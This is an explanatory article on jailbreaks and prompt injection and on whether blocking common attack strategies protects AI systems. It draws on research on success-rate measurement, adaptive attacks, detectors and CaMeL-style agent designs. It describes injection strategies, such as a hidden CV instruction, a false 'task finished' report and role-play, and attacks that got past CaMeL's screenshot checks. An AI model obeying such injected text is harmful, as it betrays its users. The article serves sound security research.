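# How far robustness against common attack strategies protects AI systems from real attacks

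## Attacks on language models and how resistance to them is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers train such models to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, which makes them usable as chatbots. With tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, a model becomes an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. Some people try to make chatbots and agents misbehave, and these attackers seem to reuse a limited number of strategies. This suggests that defenders could remove most of the danger by finding the common strategies and blocking them. Judging whether this would work requires clear definitions, because researchers use "strategy", "success" and "adaptive" in several senses, and the published figures vary greatly depending on which sense is used.

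### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework assistant trained never to swear might refuse a pupil's request for a swear word, but swear when the pupil asks for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as turning a request P that the model would refuse into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of the original P. The pupil's attack would therefore fail if the model wrote the pirate scene without swearing.

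A prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction against the wishes of its user or its operator (the business that runs the product). In a direct injection, the person using the model types the text. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a harmless example, in which a user tells an application to disregard its earlier instructions and print "hello world", and it does. In an indirect injection, the text is in material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

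Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injections. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, while *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts only some jailbreaks as injections. For a defender, the more useful difference is who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so refusal is a complete defence. In an indirect injection, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*, the user is innocent, and the email carrying the attack also holds information the user needs. An agent that stops working when it detects the attack therefore blocks it but fails the user. Indirect injections can also reach many users at once. Anthropic notes in the 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that one email sent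 to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that an application joins the developer's instructions and outside material into a single string before passing it to the model. The outside material can contain instructions of its own. Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text is added. That fix relies on a grammar that separates code from data. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it does not carry over to language models because natural language has no such grammar, and neither prompting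 nor further training reliably creates the separation inside the model. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish whether attacks succeed one time in ten or one time in a million.

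Developers try to mark the boundary with tags that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues tested whether models keep track of these tags. They put the same web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on that activity. They then applied the classifier to text that read like a user's message but was tagged as tool output. In one model, it gave "user" an average probability of 88% and "tool" 9%. In effect, the model confused the tool output with a user's message because of its style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

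### Wordings, templates and strategies

Whether attacks are concentrated depends on whether one counts strategies, templates or wordings. An attack strategy is the way an attack gets the model to misbehave, whatever its wording. In an example from He and colleagues, the strategy is to falsely report that the agent has already finished the user's task, so that the attacker's task looks like the next one. A template for this strategy is a fixed announcement with a few blanks, say for the finished task and the new one. The wording is the full text once the attacker has filled in the blanks. Replacing a flight booking with a bank statement gives a new wording of the same template. Rewriting the announcement as a system log entry gives a new template for the same strategy. The strategy changes only if the attacker drops the false report and, for example, presents the task as an item on a to-do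 list.

How concentrated attacks are depends on whether they are grouped by wording, template or strategy. A thousand injections could all be worded differently yet use only fifty templates and four strategies. A few templates cover most of the injections on the web, but a filter built for those templates could still miss injections that use the same strategies with new templates.

Published classifications can group the same attack differently. Xu and colleagues list DAN, a role-play prompt in which the model plays an unrestricted character, as a "strategy-based" attack, while Luo and Han list it as "template-based". Automatic measures of variety also have trouble distinguishing strategies, because two injections can use the same strategy with almost no words in common, and a single injection can combine several strategies. When an automated attacker called RL-Hammer was rewarded for varied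 text, according to He and colleagues, it earned the reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant sentences without changing its strategy.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal. If a tester makes K attempts on each of n tasks, and a judge marks each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, the rate per attempt is the average of all n × K marks. The rate per task is the share of tasks on which at least one of the K attempts succeeded. The two rates are equal when K is 1.

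More attempts can only raise the share of tasks broken at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods unequal numbers of attempts. One method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other scored 31% with only one. Over 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

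They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. In the original study, single tries had succeeded on 31% of these requests. With 50 tries each, at a setting that makes responses more random, the figure was 83%. (Some of the requests were harmless to begin with, which inflates both numbers.)

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports both rates for one test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an automated attacker named Shade against Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The company later repeated the test with a stronger version of Shade.

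| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Earlier Shade | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stronger Shade | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 plus detector | Stronger Shade | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In the first row, 0.3% of 8,000 attempts is about 24 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula would predict about 18 broken scenarios, but Shade broke seven. A few scenarios broke repeatedly and most never did, so readers can't calculate the share of scenarios broken from the success rate per attempt, or the reverse. An attacker who sends one email to a million agents cares about the rate per attempt, while one with a single valuable target and plenty of time cares whether it breaks at all.

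The choice of judge can change the measured success rate just as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

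Even a fairly accurate judge can produce misleading success rates. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer, because the judge overcounts successes on the first and undercounts them on the second.

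Shared benchmarks reduce some of this variation. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests with a judge that decides whether a response fulfils them. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four suites, and testers check whether an agent finishes the user's work and whether it carries out an instruction planted in the data. Neither benchmark specifies how many attempts a tester reports or which safeguards surround the model. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, Shade succeeded on 0.56% of attempts and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In the later card, it succeeded against the same model on 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 of 40 scenarios. The most likely reason is that the later runs included a safety classifier that rerouted more than half of the requests to an older, weaker model.

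### Two learned defences

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. For prompt injection, the developer first collects injections that work, usually with an automated attacker, and plants them in the data of practice tasks. One method then trains the model to copy the actions it took when the same data was clean. Another lets the model act and rewards it only if it completes the user's task and not the attacker's. The training changes the model's weights, so the defence adds little overhead when the model is in use. However, it can make the model less useful. When He and colleagues applied these methods to two small open models, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any attack fell from 62% to between 49% and 61% for one, and from 40% to between 15% and 30% for the other. A model trained on many poisoned documents may start to reject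 harmless ones that contain commands. He and colleagues' own method, which gives the model feedback on individual tokens, kept performance close to the original model's.

A detector is a separate classifier that flags or blocks suspicious inputs, outputs, or both. Anthropic uses one to inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a second detector blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. A developer can add or update a detector without retraining the model, but detectors also raise false alarms on harmless text. A list of forbidden phrases is simpler, but David C advises caution with such lists because an attacker can keep rephrasing. A learned detector should catch many paraphrases that a list misses, though how many depends on which attacks its training covered. In the last two rows of the table above, a detector stopped about four fifths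 of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but Shade still broke every scenario when given 200 tries.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the defence. The tester inserts the text, runs the model once and records the result. He and colleagues trace two meanings of "adaptive" to two research communities. Machine learning researchers usually use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers use it for an attacker who revises the attack after each attempt. An attack can be adaptive in both senses. In the iterative tests by He and colleagues, one language model rewrote the injection based on earlier results and another scored how close each attempt came to succeeding, for up to about 250 attempts per task.

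Static tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and a poor result is reliable evidence of weakness because the attacks are old and public. A good result is harder to interpret, since the model may have learned those specific attacks. Anthropic warns in its cards that fixed datasets can create a false sense of security for this reason. Shade falls between the two types of test. Gray Swan trained the earlier version on the 40 test scenarios against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged against newer ones, so it had trained on the scenarios but not against the newest defences. The stronger version was trained for longer on more varied attacks, and its success rate per attempt against Sonnet 5 was about 65 times that of the earlier version.

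### Three kinds of transfer

Protection transfers when a defence trained on one set of attacks also works against others. (Researchers also say, in a separate sense, that an attack transfers when a text that works on one model works on another.) The easiest kind of transfer is to new wordings of a known strategy. A tester can check for it by training a defence on some versions of the false "task finished" report and testing it on new ones. A defence that passes would already stop attackers who copy templates and fill in the blanks.

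Transfer to unseen strategies is a more demanding goal and is harder to test, because the tester has to keep whole strategies out of the training data and so needs a way to tell them apart. He and colleagues tested their trained models with three attack methods absent from training, but a method that searches freely may rediscover a strategy that the model was trained on. Ye and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on what the model has learned. If it recognises a web page as outside data, it can ignore even a novel command in the page, but if it has only memorised what attacks look like, it has no protection against one that looks different. They argue that current defences mostly rely on memorisation, citing the success of human and adaptive attackers against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

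Real attacks on deployed systems differ from laboratory tests in the people, tasks, tools and safeguards involved, so laboratory figures can overstate or understate the risk. Anthropic calls its Shade tests deliberately permissive because real attackers typically do not know the target deployment and risk detection with each attempt. But real attackers can also use a tool, document format or strategy that none of the 40 scenarios contains.

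## The case for defending against the common strategies first

A developer cannot prepare a model for every attack, so it has to choose which ones to deal with first. The obvious choice is to start with the strategies that attackers use most. A more ambitious version of this idea holds that a defender who blocks those strategies has removed most of the danger. That version depends on five premises:

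1. A few strategies account for most attacks.
2. Blocking a strategy also blocks its variants and close relatives, so attackers can't get past the defence by rewording.
3. Attackers switch slowly, because finding a new strategy that works costs effort.
4. Rare strategies do limited harm.
5. The attacks that researchers have measured resemble the ones that deployed systems meet.

Working on the common strategies first is justified as long as the defender expects an hour of work on them to bring more benefit than an hour of work on the rare ones. That could be true even if most of the danger remained afterwards.

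### The arithmetic

Suppose strategy i makes up a share sᵢ of all attempts and succeeds on a fraction rᵢ of them. The overall success rate per attempt is the sum of share times success rate:

A = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

For example, three strategies might make up 80% of attempts, and every strategy might succeed 20% of the time, so the overall success rate, A, is 20%. If a defence cuts the success rate of those three to 1%, they contribute 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. The other strategies still contribute 0.2 × 20% = 4%, for a total of 4.8%. Attacks now succeed about a quarter as often as before, and five sixths of the remaining successes come from strategies the defence did not affect.

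A perfect defence against the three common strategies would only bring the total down to 4%. If all strategies are equally successful, blocking those that make up a share q of attempts divides the total by at most 1/(1 − q). The limit is 5 when q is 80%, 20 when q is 95% and 100 when q is 99%. A defender who wants a hundredfold reduction therefore has to cover at least 99% of attempts, even if the defence against each covered strategy is perfect.

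If success rates differ, the most that blocking the common strategies can achieve depends on their share of successful attacks, not their share of attempts. Suppose the common strategies make up 80% of attempts but succeed only 5% of the time because models already resist them, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is then 12%, and completely blocking the common strategies removes only a third of the successful attacks. If the two success rates are swapped, the overall rate is 33%, and blocking the common strategies lowers it to 1%. The second case is more likely if attackers favour strategies because they work, and the first if they favour strategies because they are old and easy to copy.

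The result also depends on how far the defence generalises. If it stops only familiar wordings, which make up, say, 70% of attempts using the three strategies, the total falls to 9.4% instead of 4.8%. If it stops all wordings and also happens to halve the success rate of the rare strategies, the total falls to 2.8%.

These sums hold the shares fixed, which is reasonable only if attackers do not switch strategies. They also treat every success as equally harmful. Because A is a rate per attempt, it does not measure how safe a single target is from a persistent attacker.

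### Why attackers might reuse a few strategies

Security engineers have traditionally assumed that an attacker will use any weakness available. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) describes this model as a contest between one defender and one attacker who tries every attack he has until one works, so the defender is safe only if she blocks them all. Herley argues that this cannot describe the internet as a whole. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users could not each have their own persistent attacker. The model also fails to explain why most people ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

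Herley instead considers an attacker who wants money. Such an attacker needs E[G] − C > 0, where E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Many technically easy attacks fail this test. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley give the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

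Attackers can profit by attacking everyone at once with something like spam, whose total cost barely rises with the number of targets. According to Herley, only a few types of attack scale this way. They are also easy to notice because they reach so many people, and he thinks everyone needs to defend against them.

Attacks that take effort for each target are profitable only if the attacker can pick good targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, Herley calculates that the attacker needs an observable feature about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that wealth is also very unevenly spread, so an attacker who puts effort into each victim does best to ignore nearly everyone. Herley concludes that defenders can neglect attacks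 that do not scale, especially if good targets are rare and hard to identify or the proceeds are hard to turn into money.

Research has found that attacks on the web used only about 100 of some 50,000 known software flaws. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) try to explain why attackers keep using the same attacks. In their model, an attacker pays a large one-off cost to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and very little to keep using it. The income from the exploit then declines as people install patches. If an exploit initially works on a fraction θ of N machines, it still works on Nθe^(−λt) of them after time t, where λ is the rate of patching.

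The attacker develops a new exploit only when the old ones no longer bring in enough. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and less time if it earns more per machine or reaches machines that the old ones could not. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so the model predicts that attackers will rarely develop one.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records that the security firm Symantec had collected from more than a million computers by 2013. They paired successive attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same flaw. When the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs did. As predicted, attackers mostly used one exploit per software version. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first and so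 took almost no work to make. This also fits the model, in which an attacker who can develop exploits without effort can use any flaw at any time, like Mallory.

The statistical support is limited, since the fitted model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers might reuse exploits simply because few people can write them. Their data come from mass attacks and don't cover attacks by specialists on chosen targets.

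Still, part of their account seems to fit AI. They describe mass attackers as taking exploits from a shared pool instead of building their own, as someone might copy a jailbreak from a website. They also conclude that a filter that recognises the one popular exploit for a program may remove most of the risk from mass attacks, with less disruption than updating the program. This conclusion is close to the case for blocking common attack strategies in AI.

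### The record of exploited software vulnerabilities

Software vulnerabilities are a good test of this reasoning, because the CVE list publicly catalogues known flaws and several organisations track which ones attackers use. By every count, attackers use a small minority of these flaws, but the exact share depends on how exploitation is defined.

Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* counts every flaw that a worldwide network of contributors has ever seen attackers exploit. Empirical Security, which sells forecasts of exploitation, gives a newer count of the same kind in *Empirical Foundation*. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), a report for the security firm VulnCheck, compares the flaws first known to be exploited in a six-month period with the flaws published in that period. Heaton's *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (2026),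 an analysis by a small consultancy, uses a stricter list of confirmed cases.

| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia | Any ever observed | 237,687 published flaws | About 6% |
| Empirical Security | More than 18,000 observed | More than 318,000 published flaws | About 6% |
| Garrity | 495 newly exploited, January to June 2026 | Flaws published in the same period | 1.4% |
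| Heaton | 1,733 on a confirmed list | 400,837 published flaws | 0.4% |

The true share is probably higher than the strict count suggests. Empirical Security points out that attackers may have used a flaw without its monitoring detecting them. Attackers may also start using a flaw years after its publication.

Trends in the share are harder to interpret. Garrity's figure was 2.7% in late 2023, and it has fallen mainly because the number of published flaws has grown quickly. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Part of the longer-term growth comes from a rule change that let more organisations register flaws. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, does not divide one by the other.

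The formula requires the share of attempts that use the most popular flaws, whereas the 6% figure, even if reliable, is the share of flaws that anyone has exploited. Cyentia's data on how widely attackers use each flaw come closer. Half of the exploited flaws were never seen in use against more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% were used against more than one in ten. Those widely used flaws make up less than 0.3% of the catalogue (5% of 6%), or roughly 700 flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), written for Microsoft, also reports that exploitation is concentrated in a small subset of flaws. This is strong evidence of concentration, though 700 flaws is a much longer list than three strategies.

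Defenders can use this concentration because they can partly predict it. A common policy is to fix every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10, which Empirical Security says can mean acting on more than half of the catalogue. Cyentia tested an alternative called EPSS, which estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and found that it covered the same amount of risk with one sixth of the effort. The severity policy would also miss 188 of the 1,733 flaws on Heaton's confirmed list, because they scored below 7.

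In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to prioritise in a similar way, by fixing high-risk flaws quickly and deferring work on the others. CyberScoop reported that the order uses four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, whether the attack gives control of the system, and whether there is evidence of real attacks. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

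Attackers seem to be getting faster. Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In about 23% of cases, exploitation began on or before the day of publication.

But a larger supply of known flaws has not yet led to a matching rise in attacks. The number that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, even as publications surged. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. This suggests that something other than a shortage of flaws limits mass attackers, as the economic models would predict. This evidence is early, though, because many of these flaws are only months old.

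### The same argument for AI

Developers already act on a version of this idea when they train models on injections that have worked before. Conley and Chang (2026) state it more explicitly in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, which sells security products. They tested 15 commercial models on the same 2,006 single-turn prompts and grouped the prompts by "procedure", their term for a template that manipulates the model. They conclude that "single-turn failures are concentrated, not distributed" and recommend "phased, high-leverage hardening", which means defending against the procedures with the highest success rates, measuring again and then moving on to the others.

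However, they measured how often each procedure succeeds, not how often attackers use it. The most successful procedure, which they call Imposter AI, worked 37.5% of the time. The next two worked 29.2% and 27.7% of the time, and the tenth was just over 14 percentage points below the first. These are values of r, but the formula also includes s. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang warn that the results do not estimate how common anything is in the real world.

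The gap between the procedures is also fairly small. Suppose attackers used ten procedures equally often, and one succeeded 37.5% of the time while the other nine succeeded 25% of the time. Blocking every attempt that used the first would lower the overall success rate from about 26% to 22.5%, a reduction of one seventh. That may well be worth doing, but it is much smaller than the fourfold reduction in the earlier example.

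Success was spread even more evenly across strategies when the attacker could hold a conversation and respond to refusals. Conley and Chang compared five strategies for doing this, using 6,986 attacks. Averaged over all the models, the least successful strategy worked 20% of the time and the most successful, role-play, 30%, so no strategy stood out as the one that every developer should defend against first. The models differed much more than the strategies did, with about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models for each strategy. A developer could therefore still find that its own model is especially vulnerable to one strategy, and Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish results for each strategy with every release.

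They do not claim that fixing the worst weaknesses would be enough. Even against the most resistant model, 7.9% of the conversational attacks succeeded, which they consider a meaningful risk. Their results reasonably support fixing the worst weaknesses first, but provide little evidence that doing so would remove most of the danger.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A successful software patch stops the exploit from working on every machine that installs the patch, so r falls to zero for those machines. Training a model or adding a detector usually only makes an attack less likely to succeed. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 5, for instance, about 18% of attempts still succeeded with a detector in place.

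Developers can also tell more easily whether they have fixed a software flaw than whether they have blocked an attack strategy. An entry in the catalogue describes a particular flaw in particular versions of a program, and engineers can check whether the patch removes it. A strategy such as role-play can be carried out in an open-ended number of ways, so a developer that has blocked all the role-play attacks it knows of cannot be sure that others will fail.

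The economic argument is also weaker if new attacks are easy to create. A reliable exploit takes expertise and time to build, while a new prompt may take a few minutes to write. Finding one that works against a well-defended model could still take considerable effort. But the Internet Explorer case shows how quickly attackers' reluctance can disappear when adapting an old attack takes almost no work.

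AI may also lower the cost of software exploits. Carlini and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper, which Vauda summarises in *Failure got cheap*. In their simplified model, an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If that cost falls sharply, attackers can profit from targets that were not worth attacking before.

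Another difference is how quickly defences reach users. Old software exploits stay profitable because many people are slow to patch. Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. By contrast, a company that hosts its model can update it for all users at once. This protects people sooner, but it also leaves attackers with no large group of users on whom old attacks still work. They would have a stronger reason to look for new attacks, so the slow switching in Symantec's records may not apply to hosted models. It is more likely to apply to open models, since people can keep running old versions for years.

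Finally, attackers' motives vary. An injection sent to thousands of inboxes to steal money fits Herley's account well, because the attack has to pay for itself. A user who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot does not need to make a profit and may be satisfied with a single success. Herley limits his argument to financially motivated crime and accepts that blocking every attack is an appropriate aim in high-assurance settings. Whether a chatbot is such a setting depends more on the worst thing one user could do with its help than on how many people use it.

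## The case against relying on known strategies

Blocking common strategies means fewer attacks succeed today, but critics doubt this is the right goal. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning generally hold that a defence should withstand the strongest attacker who knows how it works. Others expect some prompt injections to succeed whatever the defence, and want to build agents so that a successful injection can do little damage.

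### Average-case and worst-case security

The overall success rate A in the previous section is an average that weights each strategy by how often attackers use it. A strategy that nobody has used yet has a weight of zero, even if it would succeed every time. A worst-case measure ignores these weights. If r(a) is the success rate of attack a, the worst case is

W = the maximum of r(a) over all possible attacks a

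Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of every known strategy to 1%, but an untried strategy would work 90% of the time. Then A is 1% and W is at least 90%. A rises as soon as attackers discover the untried strategy.

Testers can't measure W directly, because they can only try some of the possible attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) suggest combining several attacks when reporting results. Suppose two attacks each fool an image classifier on half of the test images, but on opposite halves. Each attack alone leaves the classifier 50% accurate, but an attacker who chooses the better one for each image fools it on every image.

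### Kerckhoffs's principle

A worst-case standard also needs an assumption about what the attacker knows. Cryptographers use Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply this principle to language models, arguing that a defence should be judged against "the strongest possible attacker", who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. Learned defences have no obvious equivalent of a key. A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but attackers can still send it inputs and see what gets through. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training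 method. By this standard, a filter is not secure if it works only because attackers don't know which strategies it covers.

Cryptography also relies on making attacks require a lot of computing power, since someone with an unlimited amount could break many ciphers. Nasr and colleagues accept defences of this kind if breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break them in a day.

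### How defences for image classifiers failed

Much of the support for the worst-case standard comes from research on image classifiers. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. To find such changes, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to increase the error and repeats the process. Researchers limit the size of the changes, for example to 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel.

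Many defences appeared to stop these attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but attackers could not find them with the usual method. With adapted attacks, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

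One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of on/off digits. Small changes in brightness had either no effect or a sudden one, so attackers had no gradient to follow. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, at 47%, because the model was trained against a stronger attack.

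Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had said that a stronger attack, covering many more of the random variations, was computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over random variations, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, and their reported results held up, which is evidence that training on attacks can provide real protection. But even the better one mislabelled more than half of the attacked images, and adversarial training gives only limited protection against other kinds of distortion.

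Defences continued to fail even after testing improved. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and circumvented every one. Most gave no protection, and the successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

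A common mistake was to test a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing always needs tailoring to the defence. The same risk seems to apply to static tests of language models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

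The comparison with image classifiers has limits. Attackers in the image studies had the classifier's weights and could calculate gradients. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on text, and in 2025 skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks. But an image attacker has to keep the changes small, while someone attacking a language model can write almost anything.

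### What the worst-case standard leaves out

Nearly every learned defence fails a worst-case test, so the test is little help to a developer choosing between them. It does not measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each one. Nasr and colleagues say explicitly that they did not set out to study this. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to break is no better than one that takes one second. That seems right for a difference of seconds, but a defence that takes a thousand times as many attempts to break could make many attacks unprofitable.

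A pass-or-fail verdict can hide how many attempts an attacker needs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Over a third of the targets therefore withstood a hundred attempts. A strict worst-case standard would still fail this model, just as it would fail one that an attacker could always breach on the first attempt.

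Requiring more effort from attackers does little to deter them when they can reuse one attack on many targets, though. If it costs $1,000 to find an injection that works on a million inboxes, the search costs a tenth of a cent per inbox. Effort matters more when attackers have to tailor each attack to its target, or when developers can quickly block newly found attacks.

### How CaMeL limits a hijacked agent

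Another response to the weakness of learned defences is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to restrict what it can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who constrain agents in ways that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think the added security is worth the loss of usefulness.

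The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL uses two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

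1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
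4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from labelled data inherits the labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a security policy, which is a set of rules that can allow or block the action based on the labels.

Suppose a message in the channel tells the agent to delete the user's files. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything. Outside data can influence which of the planned steps run, but cannot add new ones, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. CaMeL does not need to recognise the attack, so the guarantee also covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet, whereas adversarial training and detectors can't offer such a guarantee.

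### What CaMeL leaves open

The message in the channel could instead make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned but send Bob's message to the attacker. Only the security policy can prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar case mathematically. The injection cannot change the subject or body of the email, but the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and keeps its "untrusted" label. A policy that blocks all such addresses would also block the user's legitimate request. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but people who get many approval requests may stop reading them.

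Attackers can also influence which planned steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Each plan covered many possible situations, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. The researchers got the agent to click on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and having a second model confirm what was on the screen, but attacks could get past both checks.

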